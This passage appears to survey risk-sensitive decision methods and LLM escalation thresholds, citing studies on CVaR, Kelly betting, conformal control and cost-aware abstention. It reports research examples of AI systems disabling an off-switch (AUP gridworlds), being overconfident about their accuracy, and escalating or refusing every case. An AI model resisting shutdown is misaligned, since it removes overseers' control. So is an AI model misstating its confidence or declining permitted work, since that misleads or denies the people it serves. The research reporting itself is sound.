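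The agent can instead apply CVaR once, to the total. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that this equals a worst case in which nature's increases in probability share a budget, so that their product along any run may not exceed 1/α. If nature uses up the budget on an early loss, it cannot make later ones more likely. The ten risky acts now score 15.5, and the agent would prefer the safe ones only at a level below 0.305. The same level therefore makes the agent much more cautious when it applies CVaR at each step, and the gap grows with the length of the task.

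Applying CVaR to the total is closer to what most owners want, but it is harder to plan for. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that tracks how much of the budget is left, and they believed it found the best policy for every risk level at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that it can fail in a problem with three actions. The algorithm never chose one of the three, even though that action was the only optimal one at risk levels between 0.375 and 0.6875.

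*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the failure to the algorithm assigning later states risk levels that can contradict one another. The computed score can then exceed the policy's true CVaR, so the policy looks safer than it is. The paper advises developers to train a separate policy for each risk level they intend to use. The result about the shared budget still holds, since it concerns the score of a given policy, not the search for the best one.

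Entropic risk avoids the ambiguity because its penalty is the sum of the penalties for each step. The ten risky acts therefore score 10 at λ = 0.119 whether the agent applies the measure at every step or once to the total. According to Grand-Clément, entropic risk is essentially the only measure with this property. If a developer also wants a setting that does not depend on the units, only the plain average and the worst possible outcome remain.

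Fractional Kelly is simple over time as well, because the bettor stakes the same share at every step. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite a result by Bellman and Kalaba that power utilities, including the logarithm, are the only reasonable ones for which a constant share is best. An owner with another goal may not want to keep the share constant. If the goal is median final wealth, *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* finds that no constant fraction except full Kelly is consistent over time.

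### What each method needs measured

| Method | What a developer must measure | Effect of a longer log | What the owner must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional Kelly | The edge, its standard error, and the spread of true edges across bets | The fraction rises toward the owner's limit | How much to dislike swings in the budget |
| Robust planning | The number of observations of each action in each state, and the expected drift | The radius shrinks to the allowance for drift | The accepted chance that the set misses the truth |
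| CVaR | The shape of the lower tail of returns | The tail estimate improves, but the level stays the same | The level itself |

Suppose the agent has tried the risky act 20 times without a loss, which happens 12% of the time when the true loss probability is 0.1. The agent then estimates the loss probability as zero. A CVaR agent scores the act at 4 at every CVaR level and takes it. A full Kelly bettor stakes everything. The robust planner, with a radius of 0.66, assumes a loss probability of 0.33 and avoids the risky act. Only robust planning accounts for the number of trials by default. A Kelly bettor has to do so by shrinking the estimate, and a CVaR agent needs some other allowance for uncertainty in the estimate.

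The last column of the table cannot be measured because it depends on the owner's view of the losses. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) describes the size of an uncertainty set as either the level of uncertainty or "the desired degree of robustness". As more data arrive, the size should shrink if it represents uncertainty, but stay the same if it represents the robustness the owner wants.

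The case for setting caution by environment is strongest for the Kelly fraction and the radius, because they depend on the quality of local data. An owner who feels the same about losses in every environment has no obvious reason to vary the CVaR level. The drone and boat researchers did find different best levels, but they judged those levels by success and collision rates, not by an owner's attitude to losses.

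### Counting the same uncertainty twice

A developer who wants protection from both bad luck and a bad model can combine two methods. Ni and Lai (2024) show in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* that if the uncertainty set allows each probability to be multiplied by up to K, the worst-case CVaR at level α equals the CVaR at level α/K with no uncertainty set.

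Suppose one engineer sets K = 2.14 to allow for errors in the estimated loss probability, and another sets the CVaR level to 0.467 for the same reason. The effective CVaR level is then 0.218, and the agent assumes a loss probability of 46%. Either precaution alone would let the agent take the risky act at an estimated loss probability of up to 10%, but together they lower that limit to 4.7%.

This can also happen between robust planning and Kelly betting. The pessimistic loss probability of 0.214 gives a stake of 25% of wealth. If a separate staking rule applies 0.38 Kelly, the stake falls to 9.6%. Even if the pessimistic probability is exactly right, the agent gets only 60% of the growth it could have had.

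The α/K rule is exact for one decision. Over many steps, a rectangular set allows the factor K to apply again at each step, so the combined caution can be greater than the rule implies. The factor should also differ between actions, because an agent usually has more data on some than on others. Ni and Lai extend CVaR to give each action in each state its own K.

Using two methods is reasonable if one covers chance and the other covers ignorance about the model. Petrik (2023) draws the same distinction in *Safe RL*, and Han, He and Liu (2026) use a separate risk measure for each in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution exactly. She can merge both uncertainties into one distribution and look at its lowest 5%. Or she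 can calculate the average for the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution, then average those results over the less favourable half of the distributions. Han and colleagues prefer the second approach because each number then has a clear meaning.

Suppose the risky act's loss probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. If the agent averages the two to 0.1 and applies CVaR at level 0.467, the risky act scores 1 and ties with the safe act. If it instead keeps the layers separate and applies CVaR at the same level within each model, the risky act scores 2.5 under the first model and −0.5 under the second. An outer CVaR level of 0.5 counts only the worse model, so the agent chooses the safe act.

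If a longer log then shows that the true probability is 0.05, the score rises to 2.5 and the agent takes the risk, even though neither level has changed. The outer level no longer has any effect because only one model is left, but the inner level still guards against bad luck. A developer who finds two safety margins in an agent can ask whether each should shrink if the log were ten times as long. If both should, they probably guard against the same lack of knowledge, and one may be unnecessary.

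## Robots that adjust their caution after each outcome

A developer can fix a Kelly fraction, a radius or a CVaR level before deployment, or let the agent adjust it after each outcome. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Decision Theory* that a one-line rule for making these adjustments keeps an agent's average loss close to a target its owner chooses. The rules that set a drone's CVaR level from its sensors had no such target.

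### The update rule

Let λ be the caution parameter, with larger values always meaning more caution. (Lekeufack and colleagues use the opposite sign in their theory and this one in their pedestrian test.) After each step the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the setting moves by

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step.

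In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and a slower belt is the more cautious setting. The loss is the share of grasps that fail, with a target of 5%. In the simulator, 20% of grasps fail at full speed, and the failure rate is proportional to the speed, so the right speed is a quarter of the maximum. The adjustment rule was not given this speed, but over 1,000 runs it kept average failures within the target and performed as well as a rule given the right speed from the start.

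Meeting the target failure rate reduces output. According to the simulator's formulas, the robot would make about 8 successful grasps per step at full speed, compared with 4.75 at quarter speed. The update rule achieves the failure rate the owner asked for, but the owner has to decide whether dropping fewer items is worth losing 40% of the output.

### The bound and its proof

The proof needs one assumption, called eventual safety. There must be a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. K allows for delay, since even a very cautious vehicle needs time to brake. If λ starts no more than η above λ_safe, then after t steps (for any t of at least K)

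average loss ≤ ε + C/t, where C = (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K.

Adding up all the updates gives

average loss = ε + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt).

The average can therefore exceed the target only if λ has risen since the start, so we need to show that λ cannot rise far. Suppose λ climbs above λ_safe + Kη for the first time. Each step raises λ by at most η, so λ must have been above λ_safe during each of the previous K steps. By assumption, the average loss over those steps was at most ε, so λ did not rise overall. It was therefore already above λ_safe + Kη when those steps began, which contradicts this being the first time. So λ never exceeds λ_safe + Kη, and substituting this limit into the equation gives the bound.

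If ε = 0.05, the step size η = 0.1, K = 1, and λ starts 4.9 below the safe level, then C = 50. The bound allows an average loss of 0.55 after 100 steps, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.055 after 10,000. If every loss is 0 or 1, the agent could take up to 55 harmful steps in the first 100 and up to 550 in the first 10,000. C is roughly the number of harmful steps the agent may take before λ reaches the safe level. A step size of 1 would reduce C to 5.9, but λ would then jump by 0.95 after every harmful step.

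The proof does not assume that the losses follow any particular distribution or that the environment stays the same. The bound therefore holds under drift, which can invalidate a radius computed from an old log. The proof does require that the agent observe its loss after every step and that a safe setting exist. A developer can add a floor below λ_safe, similar to the floors that the law sets for clearing houses, and the bound still holds because the floor can only raise λ.

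### Frequent small harms and one irreversible harm

This guarantee is close to what the owner of the conveyor-belt robot wants, because each dropped item costs about the same and the robot can make up for careless grasps by being more careful later.

The bound offers almost no protection against a single irreversible harm. If an agent wipes an archive once in 10,000 steps, its average loss rises by only 0.0001, and the bound allows this to happen on the first step. Starting at λ_safe reduces C to 1 in the example, but the rule then lowers λ after every harmless step until something goes wrong. A target of zero would prevent this, but λ could then never fall, however safe the environment turned out to be.

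A trading simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues shows the same tendency to use up the permitted loss. The agent bought or sold a stock according to forecasts, and the owner allowed losing trades to cost up to 25% a year. When the forecasts were slightly worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.05 with the real returns, the rule held these losses at the limit, as guaranteed, whereas a Kelly bettor without an edge would have stopped trading.

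In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that guarantees on average performance implicitly assume that every mistake is recoverable. The average can approach its target while total harm keeps growing. They instead measure the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per step has a very low average loss, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 0.005%.

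Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor's can approach zero while its questions become rarer. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent also acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. It learns from the mentor's answers, so it doesn't need to cause harm to find out what is harmful.

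### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area in an overhead video of real pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. A learned model predicted where people would walk, and the robot replanned its path at every step. The planner minimised the distance to the goal minus λ times the distance to the nearest predicted person, so a larger λ kept the robot further from people. The rule raised λ whenever the nearest person was less than 2 metres away and lowered it otherwise.

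The comparison included two fixed weights and adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the size of a forbidden region around each predicted position. The table shows ACI at the fastest of its three step sizes.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 0 | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Fixed, λ = 1 | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |
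| ACI, η = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Adjusted λ, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Adjusted λ, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | No |
| Adjusted λ, η = 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | 4.0 m | No |
| Adjusted λ, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | No |

The adjusted planner reached the goal without a collision at every step size of 100 or more. At a step size of 50, λ rose too slowly when somebody came near. The largest step size also gave the shortest travel time of the adjusted runs.

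The speed at which λ rose when a person was close probably prevented collisions. The theorem doesn't explain these results because it concerns the average distance, which every planner in the table kept above 2 metres, including the one that ignored people and came within 16 centimetres of somebody.

The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one video with one start and one goal, and the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot. The two fixed weights were extremes. At λ = 1, the planner valued a metre of distance from people as much as a metre of progress. Nobody tested a weight such as 0.3, which might have been enough.

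ACI's forbidden regions sometimes grew until no path was left, so the robot stopped and people walked into it. These collisions are a problem for the safety assumption, because even standing still may not be safe in a crowd.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a crowd-navigation system that does not assume the robot always has a safe fallback. The system adjusts its margins for prediction error as the robot moves and checks each planned movement against them. If the plan fails, the robot tries slower movements, turns and braking. When none of these passes, the bound on how often the robot gets too close to people counts that step as a possible violation. A crowd that often leaves the robot without a safe option therefore weakens the guarantee, by an amount that can be read from the log.

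In simulations with 4 to 12 pedestrians, Guo and colleagues' robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every scenario and collided in at most 10%. With 8 people walking towards it, it took 39 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds for a planner that treated its adjusted margins as hard limits. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and at 95% confidence, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The researchers also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give collision rates only for the simulations.

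### Penalising the loss of future options

An agent can prevent an irreversible harm only if it recognises the danger before it acts. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises actions that change what the agent could later achieve. They were concerned that designers often specify a robot's reward wrongly and correct it later, which is too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment.

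The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could still earn on goal i if it took action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ · penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing).

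Suppose a robot has four auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut would wedge a crate in a corner and lower the value of two goals to 2. The penalty is 16 and the scale is 40, so the shortcut's reward falls by 0.4λ. If the shortcut earns 1 before the penalty and a longer route earns 0.9 with no penalty, the robot takes the longer route whenever λ is above 0.25.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off could achieve more on almost every goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

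Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. An ordinary learning agent got a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full version of AUP avoided the side effects in all five worlds, even though its auxiliary goals were random. But it had a perfect model of each world, and a version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. In larger environments, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

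The designer still has to choose λ. When λ was too small, the crate ended up in the corner again. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and gave up every auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent does useful work, which limits the risk of deploying it with too little caution. This method sets one fixed value per environment, without a stated rate of harm.

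### A fixed and an adjusted penalty through the seasons

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) combined the AUP penalty with the online update rule and compared the result with a fixed λ. Their agent crossed a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species. Animals were common in summer and sparse in winter, and the seasons repeated every 50 steps. The agent could move or wait. Its auxiliary goals were to avoid harming each species, and a step counted as harmful if the agent entered a square containing any animals.

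The researchers ran five episodes of 1,000 steps for each setting. A fixed λ of 0.2 led to harm on 22.5% of steps. The adjusted version, with a target of 22.5%, led to harm on 22.9%. At these similar rates, the adjusted version earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight. Its rate of harm also varied less between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3, as one would expect from a rule that steers towards a target.

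Overman and Bayati also ran both agents for 70 steps on the same summer grid and the same winter grid to show how each behaved. They measured harm as the number of animals in the squares that the agent entered.

| Season | Penalty weight | Harm | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusted | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
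| Winter | Adjusted | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

Overman and Bayati conclude that the fixed weight was too lax in summer and too strict in winter. The winter runs support this, since the fixed agent stood still for up to 33 steps when there was little to harm. The summer runs are less clear because the adjusted agent did less harm but also visited fewer squares, and harm per square visited was about 2.5 for both agents. Over both seasons combined, the adjusted agent did slightly more harm than the fixed one (116 against 107).

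The full episodes are better evidence than these short runs, and in them adjusting caution raised reward by about 13%. But the test didn't include a separate fixed weight for each environment, such as one for summer and another for winter. Because the seasons were regular, two weights chosen in advance might have done just as well, without harm having to occur first.

Waiting for harm before becoming more cautious is a bigger problem when conditions change suddenly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to merge into traffic that switched between patterns. The system forecast the next change and tightened its safety limit if the change looked larger than those the car had recovered from before. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, the rate of safety violations fell from 6.9% to 4.4%.

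However, the traffic had an even chance of switching at every step, so each of those 1,000-step windows contained hundreds of further switches. The ordinary car's violation rate was also just as high much later (7.0%). The result shows that the added safety measures reduced violations overall, but not that the forecasts helped the car through a particular change. Tomashevskiy also doesn't report how well the cars performed their task, so the extra caution's effect on their performance is unknown.

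### Setting the limit before the new policy runs

A developer who already has a safe policy can use its records to limit a new one from the first step. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, do this by capping how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one did. If π₀ is the safe policy and π₁ the new one, the agent takes action a in situation x with probability proportional to

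min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ).

Here, a larger value of the caution parameter β means less caution. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

Suppose a mailbox agent's old policy deletes 10% of newsletters and archives the rest, while its new policy would delete 80%. With the cap β set to 2, deleting and archiving each get a weight of 0.2, so the agent deletes half of the newsletters. If 6% of deletions are mistakes, the agent wrongly deletes 0.6% of all newsletters under the old policy, 4.8% under the new one and 3% at β = 2. An owner who tolerates a 3% error rate would want a cap of 2.

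The developer can only estimate that 6% from a sample of deletions. The method weights each old record by the capped policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of that action. It then adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It starts from the smallest β and raises the cap until the weighted average loss would exceed the owner's tolerance.

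With 1,000 newsletters on record, including 100 deletions and six mistakes, the imaginary record lowers the cap from 2 to about 1.5, and the agent deletes 43% of newsletters instead of 50%. With 100,000 records and the same error rates, the cap is almost exactly 2. The method allows for estimation error automatically, much as the radius of an uncertainty set does. It also doesn't treat a clean record as proof of safety. Even if the agent kept the old policy unchanged, it would need about 10,000 records without a mistake to meet a tolerance of one mistake in 10,000.

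Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · s,

where α is the owner's tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and s measures how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The proof requires a safe policy whose true risk is within the tolerance, and the developer must be able to compute how likely each policy is to take each action. It also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of improvement, so the software approximates them.

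The experiments tested the method on tasks where a violation wasted effort but hurt nobody. In one, a learning program chose which data to collect next from three datasets, with a limit of 20% on unusable choices. The method kept to that limit while the program's predictions improved. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a biomolecule-design problem. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

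The guarantee covers the average over all situations, so the agent could still be much less safe for one kind of message than for the rest. The guarantee also depends on future situations resembling those in the records. If the office started receiving a different kind of mail, the developer might have to run the old policy again to collect new data.

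## When a language model should hand a decision to a person

A developer who knows what a mistake costs and what a human review costs can calculate the agent's escalation threshold with a short formula. The agent's probability of being right is harder to determine, because language models often estimate it badly and it varies between environments.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose an agent's prediction is right with probability p. If the agent acts on it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If the agent escalates, a person decides, and the cost is one review whatever p is. Escalating is therefore cheaper when p is below

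τ = 1 − (review cost)/(error cost).

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's probabilities are calibrated.

Suppose the expense agent works for an office and a hospital, and having a person review a decision costs $5 of their time in both. Wrongly cancelling a subscription costs the office $20, so the agent should cancel without asking only if it is more than 75% sure that cancelling is right. The same mistake costs the hospital $250, which raises the threshold to 98%. If the agent is 90% sure, it should cancel in the office, where the expected loss from cancelling is $2, and ask in the hospital, where the expected loss is $25.

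The cost of sharing one threshold depends on how often the agent is unsure. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, the average cost per decision is

2(τ − 0.5) · (review cost) + (1 − τ)² · (error cost).

| Threshold | Office | Hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% in both | $3.75 | $18.13 | $10.94 |
| 96.3% in both (best shared value) | $4.66 | $4.97 | $4.81 |
| 98% in both | $4.81 | $4.90 | $4.85 |
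| 75% in the office, 98% in the hospital | $3.75 | $4.90 | $4.33 |

Reviewing everything would cost $5, and using the office's threshold in the hospital would cost more than three times that. Using the hospital's threshold in the office is a much cheaper mistake, so a developer who has to use a global default should choose a strict one. But even the best shared threshold loses nearly three quarters of the agent's potential savings, and almost all of that loss is in the office.

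### How overconfidence shifts the threshold

If the agent's estimates are too high by μ, it escalates only when p + μ is below τ, so its effective threshold is τ − μ. An agent that is overconfident by ten points has an effective threshold of 65% in the office and 88% in the hospital. In this example, this overconfidence adds μ² times the error cost to the cost of each decision, which is $0.20 in the office and $2.50 in the hospital. The hospital's cost rises to $7.40 per decision, and it would do better without the agent.

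Underconfidence adds less cost where errors are expensive. An agent that is ten points underconfident also costs the office an extra $0.20, but it costs the hospital only $0.10 more, because it escalates everything there.

A developer who knows that the bias is constant can correct for it by moving the threshold. That doesn't work if the bias varies between kinds of decision.

### Eight models with eight levels of caution

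DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check, and the models escalated most of those dilemmas whether or not they had information about accuracy.

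Each test was a conversation with two turns. In the first, the model received a case and usually an *accuracy signal*, a sentence on how well a simple rule predicted similar cases (for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). The model then made a prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

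In the baseline test, the prompt gave no costs. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but from very different starting points. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows when that threshold would be right, calculated by inverting the formula.

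| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly, so these figures are rough summaries.

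Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would therefore have made the agent far less cautious without changing any settings.

The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer the accuracy it seemed to assume. The assumed accuracy exceeded the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average assumed accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% across models, compared with real averages of 75% to 80%. The method relies on a model acting on its own belief about its accuracy as it would on a stated accuracy. If removing the signal also changes how willing the model is to escalate, some of the measured overconfidence is really a change in caution.

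On average, GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%). But the assumed accuracy was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments, so no single correction to the model's threshold could fix both errors.

### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to get two models to escalate at the right threshold when an error costs four times as much as a review. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the predictive accuracy for that kind of case was below 75% and acted when it was above.

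| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and the reasoning. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. Either change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its reasoning cannot be turned off completely. The scores do not show how much money the changes would save, because they count every wrong choice equally, even though a wrong choice near 75% costs almost nothing.

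Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio (how many times worse an error is than a review) and escalate if the result exceeds 1. At 91% accuracy, the result is 0.36 for the office, where the ratio is 4, and 4.5 for the hospital, where it is 50, so the model should act on the prediction in the office but ask a person in the hospital. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases in every test, including tests on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

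Without the accuracy signal, the model chose correctly in only about 84% of cases. It still did the arithmetic properly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This did no harm when an error was treated as 50 times as bad as a review, because any accuracy below 98% then leads to escalation. When an error was treated as four times as bad, the choice depended on the made-up figure, and the model chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases.

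The model had learned a rule that works everywhere, but not its own accuracy. A developer could train the rule once and reuse it, but would still have to supply each environment's costs and a measured accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy using thousands of past human decisions of the same kind, which a new deployment may not have.

### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on the newer models that have since replaced the eight it tested. The closest later test, *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers refusing to answer rather than escalating. It gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which they should have declined, and assigned each question its own error cost. Its optimal threshold has the same form as the one above, with both costs measured against the value of a correct answer.

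Newer models were not reliably better at this choice. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Turning on reasoning made all four tested models more accurate, but it clearly improved the overall score of only one and clearly lowered that of another. In three of four cases, asking models to consider the risk first helped less than a simple hint about refusing. These models had to guess how bad an error would be, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the cost ratio.

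Stating the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough if the model has no accuracy signal. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points. Over that range, the optimal confidence threshold for answering rises from 9% to 99%, but the models hardly changed how often they declined to answer. This included GPT-5-mini, which had responded to stated penalties in the escalation study. The difference may be due to the accuracy signal or to the separate turn for the decision.

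The threshold stated in a prompt can affect how often a model abstains less than the prompt's wording does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstentions by 0.8 percentage points. Frequent escalation is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows its threshold.

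A developer can instead have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini on very hard exam questions with high penalties, and its score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The model was still so overconfident that declining every question would have scored better, at 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly argues that training with such scoring rules gives a model a reason to answer only above the threshold but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

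### Measuring accuracy where the agent works

Moon's study also shows that a confidence threshold can fail when it relies on calibration from a different set of questions. He used one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, to convert the models' self-assessments into probabilities, then applied a 75% threshold to another set, PopQA. The models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the models too cautious but did no clear harm.

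In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) used local records to set a threshold. The study sorted 47,837 support tickets into eight queues, with assumed costs of 1 for a human review and 5 for a wrong queue. The formula gives a threshold of 80% for these costs. But for a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a score threshold of 0.60 had the lowest cost on a separate set of labelled tickets. On new tickets, that threshold cut the average cost from 0.76 to 0.47 and the share sent to the wrong queue from 15.3% to 3.5%. A threshold of 0.80 would have cost 18% more.

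This is consistent with the formula because the classifier was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right queue, as did about 73% of those with scores between 0.50 and 0.60. A score of 0.60 therefore meant a true probability of about 80%. Three other trained classifiers needed thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 for the same tickets and costs, so a threshold on a raw score has to change with the model as well as the environment.

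Correcting a model's average confidence does not always help in choosing which decisions to escalate. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. Gupta's correction lowered the confidence to 48% on every ticket, which is about right on average but doesn't separate the tickets the model got right from those it got wrong. In seven of eight set-ups with prompted language models, the corrected agent escalated everything. These were small or older models that had seen at most 24 examples, while the trained classifiers had learned from 33,486 tickets.

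In the eighth set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 19 of 1,000 tickets itself and got all of them right. At 95% confidence, its true accuracy could still be as low as 82.4%, barely above the threshold. Higher thresholds require much longer records. An agent with a true accuracy of 75% has less than a 5% chance of getting 11 decisions in a row right, but at 98% accuracy it takes 149 decisions in a row for the chance to fall below 5%. The hospital would therefore need about 14 times as many error-free reviews as the office before letting the agent act alone on one kind of decision.

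Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) chose a review policy for each of 16 agent systems on one set of medical-record audits, then tested it unchanged on another. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If a flawless reviewer checked cases at random, reviewing about 12% of them would raise accuracy to 76% on average, so part of the required review may come from having to show statistically that the system meets the target.

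### When the reviewer can also be wrong

So far the person has always been right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies agents that hand work to a stronger model, which may fail too. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes

τ = q − (review cost)/(error cost).

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the office's threshold falls from 75% to 70% and the hospital's from 98% to 93%. Reviewer fatigue, a known problem with permission prompts in coding agents, lowers the reviewer's accuracy (q) further.

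The developer should measure q on the cases the agent escalates. Shaikh paired a small coding model with a larger one on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the smaller one had failed. People may also do worse on the cases an agent finds hard.

Shaikh's agent updates its estimate of success while it is still writing, a method he calls Bayesian self-escalation. Each new piece of text provides evidence, such as how evenly the model's probability is spread over possible next words. A formula fitted to past attempts turns this evidence into a probability of success, and the agent hands the task to a larger model when that probability falls too low. On the programming tasks, it escalated 37% of the time, on average 29% of the way through an answer. Its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone, and the two models together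 generated about as much text as the small model would have alone. Deciding whether to escalate only after each answer was finished took 41% more text for similar accuracy. The comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger one costs more to run, and it covers only one pair of models.

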